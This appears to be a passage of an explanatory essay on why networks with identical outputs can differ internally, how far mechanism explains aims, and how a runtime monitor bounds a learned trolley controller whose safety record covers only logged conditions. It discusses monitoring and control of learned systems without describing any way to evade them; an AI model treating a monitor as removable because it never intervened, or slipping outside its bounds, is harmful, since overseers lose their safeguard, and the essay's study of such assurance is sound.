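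Two networks can differ internally and still give the same output for every input. Suppose one tiny network multiplies its input by 1 and then by 6, while another multiplies by 6 and then by 1. Both always return six times the input. If an error adds 0.1 to the value in the middle, the first network's output is off by 0.6 and the second's by 0.1. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses this effect in larger networks of the same simple kind. Networks with identical outputs can also differ in what a researcher can read from their internal values, so failing to find a certain quantity inside a network is weak evidence about how the network will behave.

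Two networks can produce the same output in different ways, and changing their weights can expose the difference. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks that draw the same picture of a skull until their weights are changed slightly. One represents the skull's symmetry internally, while a conventionally trained one draws the two halves through separate, tangled pathways.

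Even a full account of a controller's mechanism may not reveal an aim. The rule "brake after 162 cycles" completely explains the timer network's braking, and calling the braking an attempt to save time adds nothing. Describing a complicated controller as having aims is often a convenient way to predict what it will do, and this is reasonable as long as somebody tests the predictions in new conditions.

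### When behaviour is enough

Many safety decisions do not require any of this. If the owner wants to run the trolley tomorrow on the same route, behind the same working monitor, it doesn't matter which of the two networks is driving. Both stop at 18.2 m, and the monitor would intervene if either failed to. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues more generally that when a monitor limits what a learned controller may do, some claims about the system's safety need not depend on the controller being correct. Schwall and colleagues judged Waymo's cars entirely by what they did or would have done, without examining the networks.

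The cause of the controller's behavior matters once the owner wants to run the trolley in conditions the log doesn't cover. With the monitor in place, runs from 5 m under the timer network would still be safe, but each one would trigger full braking. If the owner also removed the monitor because it had never intervened, then even after a year of perfect log entries, the trolley would crash on its first run from 5 m.
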